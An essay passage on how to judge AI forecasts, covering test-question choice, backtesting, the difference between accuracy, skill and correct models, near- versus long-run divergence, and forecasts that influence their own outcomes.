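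This makes the choice of test questions very important, and good ones are hard to find for AI. Experts already know the important past results or can look them up. Questions about the next few months avoid this problem, but people can answer most of them well by extending a trend, which is little evidence that they can judge whether AI could one day run a company. One new model can also determine the answers to several questions at once, so ten questions may provide little more information than two or three.

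Scores also depend on the period the test questions cover. Anyone who habitually expects fast progress would score well on questions about benchmarks between 2022 and 2025. If progress then slowed, the experts given the most weight for their scores would make the largest errors.

Researchers can test AI forecasters on old questions by giving a model only documents written before the answer was known. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, did this with 1,417 questions and could detect a difference of 0.004 in Brier scores. Human experts can't forget what happened, so researchers have to wait for new questions to resolve. Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait, but it compares forecasts with other forecasts rather than with events.

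### Accuracy, skill and the right model

A correct prediction can support the claim that the forecast was accurate, that the forecaster is skilled, or that the model behind the forecast is right. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before.

Comparing a forecast with the result shows whether it was accurate, but not whether the forecasters were skilled at dating milestones. The 2016 respondents accurately predicted when AI would be able to write school essays, but a similar group, apparently using similar reasoning, did very badly six years later.

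Forecasters need to answer many questions, preferably independent ones, to show skill. Someone who guesses on ten even-chance questions has a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight right. If all 421 people in the 2025 survey had guessed on ten such questions, about 23 would have done that well. So someone who is noticed only because they did well once may simply have been lucky.

Accurate forecasts don't show that a person's model of AI is right. The no-change rule did better than individual forecasters in the XPT, although it involves no assumptions about what causes change. In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Epoch AI explains how this can happen with the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades. Two people with such different views can make the same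 forecasts of next year's test scores, and so be equally accurate, while disagreeing about how well those scores indicate AI's ability to do everything else.

To test a model of AI's future, researchers need a question on which different models give different answers. METR asked forecasters to identify such questions in its pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). Experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress, then said how their estimates would change if AI did well on various tests. If AI did better than people on open-ended research projects that take a month, the experts' median estimate would rise to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%. But both groups agreed that AI beating people on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, would barely change their estimates, because many already expected it by 2027. AI passed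 the human level on RE-Bench in 2025, which by the forecasters' own account should hardly have changed their views on the chance of a threefold acceleration.

### From next year to the next century

Two models can agree closely about the near future and still be very different in the long run. Suppose Rita and Sam both think that some measure of AI's ability is doubling every year. Rita expects this to continue, while Sam thinks the measure can never exceed 100 times its present value and will slow down as it gets close. If it starts at 1, their forecasts are:

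| Years ahead | Rita | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.98 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 24 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91 |

After a year, Rita's and Sam's forecasts differ by 1%, which is too little to detect with a measure as uncertain as METR's. After ten years, Rita's forecast is eleven times Sam's. They would appear equally skilled in a one-year tournament, so nobody could tell from the results which of them to trust about the next decade.

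Short-run questions may also require different abilities from long-run ones. Forecasters can answer many short-run questions well by knowing the current trend and expecting little change. The answers to long-run questions about AI depend more on whether the trend will break and on events with no precedent.

In the XPT, short-run accuracy was unrelated to people's views on existential risk. However, the 38 questions covered several subjects, and few tested the beliefs about AI on which the two sides disagree.

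More XPT questions will resolve in 2030, but they may be less useful for comparing specialists with superforecasters than their number suggests. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Specialists gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, so if he does, the specialists will have given the actual outcome nine times the probability that superforecasters did. Both groups think it more likely that he won't, but that outcome would hardly distinguish between them, because superforecasters gave it a 99% chance and specialists 91%, a ratio of only about 1.1 to 1.

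### Forecasts that change what they predict

A published forecast can also affect the outcome, and METR's time-horizon chart may already be doing so. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI companies have competed to beat each other's scores on it, and have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope that the curve will keep rising. If investors pay for more computing power because they believe the trend will continue, they help it continue, and a forecast that extended the line could prove right partly because others believed it.

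Companies may also concentrate on what the chart measures. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the chart's tasks are unrealistic, partly because a computer has to be able to score them. If developers train their models mainly on such tasks, horizons could keep growing while AI's usefulness in ordinary jobs grows more slowly. Some respondents to the 2025 survey predicted fast progress on SWE-bench Verified because they knew companies were working hard to improve their scores on it.

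A warning can make a forecast less accurate by prompting people to prevent the event. Suppose an expert gives a major AI-enabled attack on the power grid a 20% chance over the next five years. The government responds by paying for better defences, which reduce the chance to 2%, and no attack happens. The expert's Brier score is 0.04, while a colleague who said 1% and advised doing nothing scores 0.0001. Lower scores are better, so the colleague looks like the better forecaster even though the expert's warning may have prevented the attack.

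She could have avoided the bad score by giving a conditional forecast of 20% if the government did nothing and 2% if it improved the defences. Since the government improved them, only the 2% would be scored, and she would get 0.0004. But nobody would ever find out whether the 20% was right, even though the government acted because of it.
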